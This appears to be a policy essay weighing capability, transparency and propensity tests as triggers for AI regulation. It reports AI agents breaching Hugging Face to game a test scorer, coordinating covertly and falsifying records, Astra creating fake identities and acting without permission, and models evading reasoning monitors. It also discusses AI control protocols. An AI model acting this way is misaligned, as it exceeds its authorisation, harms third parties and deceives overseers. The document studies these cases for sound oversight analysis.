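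In December 2025, OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every test, monitoring a model's reasoning worked much better than monitoring only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement-learning runs did not obviously make models harder to monitor. The results were much worse on one test of whether a model's reasoning shows that it is trying to please the user.

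OpenAI also found that developers can gain some monitorability by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. Such a model can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. It needs more computing power and may be slightly less capable, a trade-off OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. This makes monitorability a more practical subject for regulation than full interpretability, since a developer whose model scores badly has a way to improve it.

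By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its new Astra model compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested Astra both with and without an incentive to evade the monitor.

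OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based mostly on tests in which it had told the model to do so. It found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests. A model that is harder to monitor therefore doesn't necessarily behave worse, but its good record is harder to trust.

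Some experts worry more about the design of later models. Astra uses a *looped transformer*, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token, so it can do more of its reasoning without text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that OpenAI's choice would normalize the technique and lead other companies to build models with completely opaque reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

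For a regulator, Astra is some evidence that the measure works, because the measure picked up a change that OpenAI had no commercial reason to want. A law could also respond to a fall in the score from one model to the next without first settling what score is safe. But comparisons between companies are harder. A hint test is informative only on questions where the hint often changes the answer, so two models may in effect be tested on different questions. Outsiders also need to see the full reasoning, and OpenAI could compare its models only with those whose developers reveal it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, have released most of their datasets and the code for the metric, so a regulator with access to the raw reasoning could repeat many of the tests.

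### Finding a fault without being able to correct it

Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues to show that finding a problem doesn't guarantee a fix. Basu and colleagues measured a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazards in a model's internal activity and seeing them reflected in its output.

Konrad and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues, who compared ways to *steer* a model, or push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Ordinary prompting and further training worked better than methods based on *sparse autoencoders*, tools that split a model's internal activity into features. In *AuditBench*, steering models towards honesty reduced the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

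These results seriously weaken a developer's argument that its model is safe because the developer can see and correct what happens inside it. They matter less for a trigger, which only determines whether strict duties apply. If a scan reliably found signs of deception, a regulator could keep the model under those duties even if nobody knew how to remove the deception.

Scans of this kind have had some success. One group of models in *AuditBench* had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the agent found in only one of 16 attempts through chat. It succeeded in eight attempts with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Two of the tools that used only varied prompts reached 15. In Taylor and colleagues' game, simple detectors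 called probes correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model, but they also raised false alarms about harmless models.

Interpretability tools can therefore give an investigator a good lead, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use one. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder highlighted features about programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A score based on what a tool displays would overstate what its users understand, so a regulator should score the conclusions that investigators reach with the tool.

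### Reasoning that only looks readable

If regulators imposed lighter duties on models whose written reasoning looked safe, developers would be under pressure to train the reasoning to look that way. This could produce a model that still makes dangerous plans but no longer writes them down. OpenAI believes written reasoning is informative partly because training doesn't penalize anything the model writes there.

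The usual reply is that graders shouldn't see the reasoning during training. The reward would depend only on the answer or the completed task, and a separate team would measure monitorability afterwards. This removes the most direct pressure, and a regulator could check it by inspecting what the grader receives. Some indirect pressure would remain. OpenAI points out that length limits encourage models to write less of their reasoning, and that models may learn to avoid reasoning that tends to lead to poorly rewarded answers.

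Developers could also game the score through selection, without ever training on it. Suppose a company produces 10 versions of a model, all of which conceal misconduct, and each has an independent 10% chance of looking clean on the test. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

and the company could release that one in good faith. A regulator would need a record of every version that the company tested, and some tests that it keeps to itself.

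Some measures are easier to game than others. A score for how readable a model's reasoning is, like the one Emmons and colleagues proposed, rewards text that looks clear. A score that checks the reasoning against verified cases of cheating is harder to game, because it falls when a model cheats after innocent-looking reasoning. OpenAI admits that this kind of test becomes less informative as models misbehave less, because there are fewer cases to detect. A developer could also train its model to admit to cheating in situations that resemble the published tests.

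The model may also distort the score without its developer's help. Before Astra, OpenAI warned that evaluations could overestimate monitorability if models became able to reshape their reasoning when they detected that they were being monitored. Forkast reports that a measure of how well models control their written reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Models don't necessarily use this control to deceive, but together with their growing ability to recognise tests, it makes a high monitorability score less reassuring than it was in 2025.

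### What a regulator could certify now

A regulator could already certify some narrow claims. It could use causal scrubbing to certify that a particular explanation accounts for a given share of a small network's performance on a given set of data. It could certify auditors' detection and false-alarm rates on specified kinds of planted flaw. For a frontier model, it could certify how often a named monitor caught specified kinds of misbehaviour, and whether that rate was higher or lower than for the previous model.

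None of these would certify that a frontier model has no hidden goal, that its developers could predict what it would do in untested situations, or that its reasoning would stay informative if it tried to evade a monitor. A poor result could reasonably bring extra duties, because a demonstrated failure to detect misbehaviour is a definite weakness. There is much less reason for a good result to remove duties from a model that can cause severe harm.

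Every frontier model would fail a test that required a full explanation of its behaviour. But monitorability scores differ between models, as they did between Sol and Astra, so for now they are the most useful of these measures for sorting powerful models.

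## Which test tracks misuse

Monitorability scores are less useful against misuse, because the danger comes from what the user wants, and the model may do exactly what the user asks. Capability is therefore the better test for deciding which systems need safeguards against misuse, although test scores can differ greatly from how much a model helps in practice. Transparency matters more after that decision, because several of the safeguards depend on it.

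### When the intent comes from a person

Suppose the readable break-in program can certainly get into a particular hospital's network, there is a 10% chance each year that a criminal tries, and half of such attempts are not stopped. The yearly chance of harm is then 100% × 10% × 50% = 5%.

Now suppose an engineer publishes a perfect explanation of the program. The program is as capable as before, and the criminal still wants the money and might even use the explanation to adapt the program to other targets. Only the chance that nobody stops the attempt could fall. If the hospital's staff learn from the explanation how to recognise the attack, that chance might drop to 20%, and the yearly chance of harm to 2%. If they never read it, the chance of harm stays at 5%, because understanding a system reduces misuse only if somebody uses that understanding to prevent it.

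The opaque spam filter, by contrast, can't break into anything, so the product is zero whatever a criminal intends. Yet an interpretability criterion would regulate the filter and exempt the break-in program.

Supporters of transparency can reply that testers may miss a dangerous ability in an opaque model and a criminal may later find it. That risk is a good reason to impose provisional duties when capability tests are inconclusive, but a weak one for regulating every opaque system, since most have no such ability.

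People can also do some harm without AI, so what matters is *uplift*, the improvement a model gives over other resources such as the internet. If $N$ people try something, and their chance of success is $p_0$ without the model and $p_1$ with it, then

$$\text{extra successes} = N(p_1 - p_0)$$

If 1,000 people each try once, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without the model, a model that quadruples that chance adds three successes on average. If 10 people try, it adds 0.03. Regulators therefore have to combine a measurement of how much a model multiplies the chance of success with an estimate of how many people would try, which no test of the model can provide.

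### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless one. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the classifiers that block dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

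| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core success rate assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core success rate forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The trial is evidence against the large uplift that its planners and the forecasters expected, but it can't rule out a smaller one. So few people finished the core tasks that the AI group's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to more than two and a half times as high. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

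In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, people with models were estimated to be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task as people without them, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 recorded steps, so a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

Benchmarks had suggested that models help novices much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. Both studies used models of about the same generation, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks, which Zhang and colleagues' participants did entirely on a computer.

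Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Laboratory work also takes manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But a more skilled user might gain more from the models than these novices did, because in Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than the novices who used them.

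Other studies are just as hard to reconcile. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares two controlled studies from 2024 that found no significant uplift with a later trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold. The studies differ in models, participants and tasks, so a regulator can't average them into one uplift figure. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to exist yet, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

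### Simulated networks without defenders

Computer attacks need no manual skill, and a model can carry them out itself. Test results should therefore be closer to a model's real ability in cybersecurity than in biology. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to complete a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

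AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview was twice as good, but it also completed a second range, based on industrial control systems, that the earlier version had failed.

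These networks are easier targets than many real ones. The model starts with access to the network, no one is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but can't say whether it would succeed against good defences. A harder range adds basic protections such as antivirus software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, no model that AISI had tested by June had completed it, though one had reached step 21 of 23.

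The ranges can also understate ability. AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens and expects models would do better with more. A well-funded attacker could pay for a longer attempt.

Some evidence suggests that these skills carry over to real systems. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of the institute's own research platform for faults. They found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But the staff were defenders working on their own system, and they ran the search rather than leaving it to the models. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* also cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily carry over to real use.

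Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release caused no catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the claim that such scores make disaster imminent, but it doesn't show that the models lack the ability. There would also have been no catastrophe if few capable people had tried to cause one, or if safeguards had stopped them. The studies here all measure steps towards harm, and none shows how often a model with a given score leads to actual harm.

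### A close judgement on Mythos 5

When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June 2026, it treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in protecting crops from disease. Six biologists each worked with the model and an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. Experts estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. No team worked without the model, so the time saved is an estimate.

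But the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were really new, and it sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. In a separate planning exercise, every team's plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test scores because AI tends to perform worse in real settings than on tests, and it couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

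In the assessment's chemistry tests, people with more expertise got more out of the model, and Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. So despite the reassuring result of the novice trial, a model that does little for a beginner might do a lot for a state laboratory. A regulator who tested only novices would miss this, while one who relied only on benchmarks might overestimate the danger from novices.

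Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that detect risky requests. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. So Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, although its underlying model is much more capable.

A regulator using a capability trigger should test a model without its safeguards and consider them only when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it tested only Fable 5 as sold, the model could fall below a threshold that it would exceed without its classifiers. Anyone who stole the model would get the underlying ability, and Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of stealing it. An interpretability criterion wouldn't separate Fable 5 with its classifiers from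 Fable 5 without them, since people understand the underlying model equally well in both cases.

### Safeguards that depend on transparency

After selection, auditability helps a developer detect and trace abuse. A person planning an attack can split it into many requests that look harmless separately. Mythos 5 sometimes detects this within one conversation and refuses the later requests, but if the plan is spread over several accounts, only someone with records from all of them can see it. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 users must allow 30 days of data retention. Users give up some privacy when such records are kept, and 30 days may be too short to catch a plan carried out slowly.

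Partial knowledge of a model's internals can also help stop misuse. Anthropic screens all of Fable 5's traffic with a probe that checks the model's internal activity for signs of cyber misuse. When the probe flags something, a second model helps decide whether to block the conversation. Developers can build such a probe without understanding the whole model, as long as they can find an internal signal that correlates with dangerous requests.

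A more ambitious use of interpretability would be to find out whether training has removed dangerous knowledge or only taught the model not to reveal it. This matters if someone steals the model, because further training can often undo a refusal. For now, evaluators can learn more by trying that further training themselves. If the ability returns easily, it was probably only suppressed. A reliable interpretability scan would be valuable when it doesn't, because evaluators still can't be sure that the ability is gone.

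Outside access gives a regulator more than the developer's word that the safeguards work. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and none found a method that worked across most tasks. AISI tested the final safeguards directly and found partial ways around them within days, though it couldn't reliably get the model to complete long attacks. The results don't contradict each other, because the test conditions differed, but anyone who had seen only the competition results would have been too confident in the safeguards.

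People without such access can also check a developer's reasoning when the evidence is published. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers examine how Anthropic reached its judgement on that model.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers set by training, is an extensive form of transparency because it lets anyone download, run and study the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* credits open weights with enabling some kinds of safety research and letting users keep their data private and adapt models to their needs. But an open-weight model can still be just as hard to explain as a closed one.

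Open weights also remove many safeguards against misuse. The developer can't monitor private copies, ban a user or withdraw the model, and people with the weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Suppose an attempt at misuse has a 5% chance of going unstopped before the weights are published and a 50% chance afterwards. Each attempt is then ten times as likely to cause harm, even though the model is no more capable and researchers can study it more easily. A law that gave developers lighter duties in return for publishing weights would increase the risk of misuse.

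The increase hardly matters for weak models, because ten times a very small amount is still small. But leading open models are no longer weak. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested only cyber skills, and it can't say whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

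The gap gives defenders some time to prepare. But the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the frontier, so a dangerous open model half a year behind could fall outside it. This makes the definition poorly suited to misuse. A threshold for misuse should instead describe a fixed dangerous ability, and change only if defences or the evidence about the danger improve.

### Selecting by ability

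For misuse, the trigger should be the underlying model's ability to help with a specific kind of serious harm. The errors of a capability test are tolerable at this stage. If benchmarks overstate what novices can do, the regulator will include some models that pose little danger, which burdens legitimate users. thezvi complains, for example, that Fable 5 hands over a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to the older model. But a regulator can relax safeguards after better tests, whereas a transparency criterion would exempt a dangerous model because it is well understood, and studying the model further would not correct that error.

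Cheap benchmarks could identify which models need a closer look, and trials with both novices and experts could then measure how much those models help. The draft European Code of Practice that Vanschoren discusses already lists human uplift studies among the accepted methods of evaluation. But such trials are too slow to be the only test. The novice trial ran from June to August 2025 and was published in February 2026, by which time developers had released more capable models.

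Transparency should then influence which safeguards a selected model needs. If a developer keeps records of use and lets outsiders attack its safeguards, a regulator has some basis for allowing wide access to the model. Neither measure works on private copies, so if the developer plans to publish the weights, the regulator has to judge the model's full capability before release.

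## Which test tracks loss of control

How likely an AI system is to try to escape its operators' control depends on its own tendencies rather than an outsider's intent, so two equally capable models can pose very different risks. Capability shows which models could do serious harm, but it helps little in ranking the models that pass that threshold. The incidents of 2026 suggest that among those models, their tendencies matter most, and neither a capability test nor a transparency test measures these directly.

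### A model that can't do harm

A model that can't do serious harm is safe whatever its goals are. In a 2024 post sketching possible safety cases for future models, Anthropic calls this probably the cleanest argument that the AI of the time would not cause a catastrophe. Like the case for capability triggers, the argument relies on the fact that the chance of harm can't exceed the chance that the model is able to cause it. The developer doesn't have to know anything about the model's goals, including any it might be hiding.

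Capability tests stop putting a useful limit on the chance of harm once they can no longer rule out a model's ability to do the damage. If the model may well have that ability, the upper limit rises towards 100%. Suppose two models are both certainly able to do the damage, and an attempt by either has a 10% chance of not being stopped. If one has a 50% chance of trying and the other a 0.1% chance, the risks are 5% and 0.01%. A capability test gives both models the same result, although the first is 500 times as dangerous.

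Tests of whether a model is dangerous also become less reliable at this point, because the model may be able to interfere with them. Anthropic's post describes a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it could sabotage their work over many separate tasks, behave differently when tested, or undermine the checks they use it for.

### What could replace the argument

Anthropic's post divides the remaining risk into two parts:

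$$P(\text{misaligned and catastrophe}) = P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{misaligned})$$

A model is *misaligned* if it has aims or tendencies that its developers would reject. The chance that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe depends on its ability and on the chance that nobody stops it. If a model has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance of a catastrophe from misalignment is 5% × 2% = 0.1%.

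In one of the post's sketches, the developer uses interpretability to search the model for internal features linked to deception or harmful plans, and ends any session in which the most worrying ones become active. It also adjusts features related to what the model treats as true, so that the model acts as if nobody were monitoring it, and checks whether its behaviour changes. If this worked, it would make tests of propensity much more trustworthy, because a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test.

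Anthropic lists serious problems with the idea. A feature for harmful plans would probably also activate when the model writes about Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. The developer might miss important features, and the model might detect that something odd had happened to it.

A different sketch, called *AI control*, assumes that the model may be misaligned and tries to limit the damage. A weaker model that the developer trusts monitors every output, blocks the doubtful ones and refers the most suspicious to staff. The same worst-case reasoning makes capability triggers attractive, but AI control also limits the chance that an attempt by the model to cause harm would succeed. The protection disappears if someone steals the model, since the thief won't run the monitor. The developer might also have to delay a release despite having almost no concrete evidence that the model was a threat.

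The remaining sketch examines what a stage of training rewards, to rule out one way a model could become misaligned. Anthropic thought none of the three sketches fully succeeded, and it knew of no promising way to show in general that a model was not misaligned.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models broke into parts of its production systems while OpenAI was measuring the models' skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI described the breach in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Staff from METR and Redwood Research conducted a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

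In the ExploitGym test, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use it to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran the agents in environments that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from each other. Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves.

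Agents that were stuck discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to find out how the test scored their answers. They had already worked out the hidden strings, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them as well. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have received full marks without the attack.

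The breach clearly required capable agents. They found previously unknown flaws, and in under 13 hours they went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. A weaker model with the same impossible tasks and the same inclination to cheat would probably have failed to break in.

Capability was not sufficient, though. METR describes an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part, although it presumably had similar abilities to the agents that attacked. Even an agent that seems to have been central to the attack vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, because it regarded this as manipulating a real person. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Since copies of one model can choose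 differently in similar circumstances, propensity is better understood as a rate than as a fixed trait.

### Reasoning that people read too late

The agents were open in their written reasoning. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an automated classification found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer and 21 in helping other agents, but METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

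This openness did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI had mainly monitored the written reasoning of coding agents used by staff, not of agents in research runs. OpenAI also had other warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

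OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the reasoning was so explicit, but OpenAI improved the system after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if the people who receive it stop the run, and in June they did not.

Reading the records afterwards was difficult too. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in falsification and can't rule out subtler ones. The agents showed much less interest in disguising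 their reasoning. Their written thoughts may therefore be better evidence in this case than the recorded actions, but a model that expected people to read its thoughts might not leave such evidence.

### Whether a trigger would have caught the research model

A capability trigger that applied only at release would have missed the research model, because OpenAI never planned to release it. One that waited for test results would have come too late, because the breach happened during the test. A trigger that imposed provisional duties on models whose abilities were still uncertain would have worked better. The research model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. By 26 June, agents had shown their ability by taking over OpenAI's package store.

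Whether a transparency trigger would have covered the research model depends on the kind of transparency it tests. An interpretability criterion would have covered it along with every other frontier model. A monitorability criterion might have exempted it or placed it under lighter duties, despite the damage it did, because a monitor could easily have detected misconduct in such candid reasoning. An auditability criterion would have been more useful if inspectors had asked whether anyone was monitoring the research runs, although that question concerns the developer's procedures more than the model.

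A behavioural test of propensity would probably have raised an alarm, but OpenAI built one for this kind of behaviour only after the breach. When it reviewed old training records, it found that cheating, out-of-bounds probing of computer systems and serious unauthorised communication between agents had all become more common as training went on. In some cases, training had rewarded the misconduct because the agent got the right answer. Anthropic's sketch about rewards was meant to find this sort of cause, and a review in June could have found it.

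Even then, the result would have depended on the test conditions. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software its customers use. A test in those conditions would have been reassuring about the product, but it would have understated the risk in the research runs.

The number of agents matters too. If better instructions reduce the chance that one agent starts something harmful from 10% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents does so is still above 99.99%. At Hugging Face, agents also followed one another. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them soon joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time would not show how readily agents join in what others have started.

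METR's investigation left open some of the most important questions about propensity, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry, which would also trace the behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last such warning.

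### Two propensity tests with opposite results

Propensity tests are a third kind of evidence. They measure how often a model does something it should not, rather than whether it can. Like capability tests, they rely on behaviour and don't require anyone to understand the model's internals. A rule based on them is therefore neither a capability rule nor a transparency rule.

OpenAI's new test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. The UK's AISI also tested both models in a simulation where they could carry out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for an attack, and the targets were outside the task. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain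 attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports the results. The Astra tested was a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unrequested attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks much safer than Sol on OpenAI's test, but more than four times as dangerous on AISI's. Ability could explain part of the difference, because AISI's figures count only completed attacks. In an invented example, Sol tries to attack in 25% of runs and succeeds in a quarter of those attempts, while Astra tries in 30% and almost always succeeds. Sol would then complete an attack in about 6% of runs and Astra in about 29%, even though their propensity to attack is nearly the same. To measure propensity separately from ability, a tester has to count failed attempts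 too.

But greater skill can't explain everything Astra did. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket notes that Astra created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without receiving it.

OpenAI's 0% is also a narrow result. One version of its test plants a second hidden string in the software around the task, as a temptation to cheat. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that Astra could pass OpenAI's published tests while only pretending to share its developers' aims, and questions whether Astra recognised this one as a test. The post doesn't establish that Astra is pretending, but a model that resists a temptation based on the last incident may not resist a different one, and AISI's simulation suggests that Astra doesn't always resist.

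A model might behave worse in a simulation if it realises that nobody can get hurt. However, an accident at AISI gives some evidence that models also misbehave outside simulations. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted without authorisation against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers disabled, took the other two. The split may partly reflect how often each model ran. The agents may also have mistaken their real targets for part of the exercise.

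### A release stopped by behaviour

In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described the clearest case so far of propensity affecting a decision. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A capability threshold alone would not have led to this decision. OpenAI had already found that the previous Astra reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and released it with its most dangerous functions restricted. The deciding factor seems to have been the new model's behaviour. However, the evidence is a press account of OpenAI's own tests, and the company was free to choose a different standard.

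The table compares what each kind of test could have shown before the harm or the decision.

| Case | Capability trigger | Transparency trigger | Propensity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Yes, if duties began before testing | Yes for interpretability, perhaps not for monitorability | Probably, but the specific test came later |
| AISI's live-internet accident | Yes, from earlier cyber tests | Yes for interpretability | Unclear |
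| Astra in AISI's simulation | Yes, at the Critical level | Yes for both, as its monitorability had fallen | Yes in AISI's test, no in OpenAI's |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Almost certainly | Yes for interpretability | Yes |

The capability and interpretability tests do well in the table mainly because they flag every leading model. They would also have flagged an equally capable model that behaved perfectly. The propensity tests missed more, but only they could have given a reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and release a better-behaved model of the same capability.

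### Understood and still misaligned

A defender of capability triggers can accept all this and still treat any capable model as dangerous, because nobody can yet verify that its tendencies are harmless. OpenAI applies this reasoning to its own models in *Path to Astra*, which says that a model with Astra's abilities needs safeguards against malicious users and against its own unauthorised actions, both during development and before release.

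Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. Both the Hugging Face breach and AISI's accident happened during cyber tests, and OpenAI had removed safeguards to measure its models' full ability. The strict duties would therefore have to cover the tests too.

Supporters of transparency can point out that the agents' written reasoning revealed why they attacked Hugging Face. Most were trying to cheat a scorer, and knowing this helped OpenAI decide what to change in training. A test of behaviour might have shown only that they attacked. Reliable interpretability could do more, by revealing a harmful tendency before any test provoked it. OpenAI now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions throughout, and a model has to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, according to the company's safety overview for Astra.

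But a model can be misaligned even when people understand it well. By the end of August, investigators had a fairly detailed account of the goals of the research model's agents and how the attack was meant to advance them. That knowledge didn't make the model any safer to run. OpenAI had stopped all use of it on 25 July and restricted access to the stored copies. A criterion that gave lighter duties in return for better understanding would have wrongly eased the duties that applied to this model.

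Hubinger's version of the criterion avoids this mistake because he asks developers to show why they expect good behaviour, and a developer that knows its model cheats can't do that. But the regulator is then judging how the model is likely to behave, and using transparency to decide how much to trust the evidence. A developer's clean test result deserves more weight if outsiders can read the model's reasoning and check whether it treated the test as real. OpenAI's 0% for Astra therefore deserves less weight than the same result for Sol would have, because Sol's reasoning was easier to monitor.

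## Ways of combining the two tests

A law could combine capability and transparency in one trigger, but some combinations would exempt the break-in program and others would put every spam filter under strict duties.

### Four rule designs

An "and" rule imposes strict duties only on systems that are both capable and opaque, while an "or" rule imposes them on systems that are either. A rising-proof rule, like the one Hubinger proposed, requires a developer to show more understanding of a more capable system to avoid the strict duties. A presumption rule applies the strict duties when there is evidence that a system is capable, unless the developer proves that the system shouldn't be subject to them.

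The table shows which systems would face strict duties under each rule, assuming that a system is opaque if people can't follow its workings and that the presumption rests on capability tests.

| System | "And" rule | "Or" rule | Rising proof | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scorecard | No | No | No | No |
| Spam filter | No | Yes | No | No |
| Readable break-in program | No | Yes | No | Yes |
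| Frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless rebutted |

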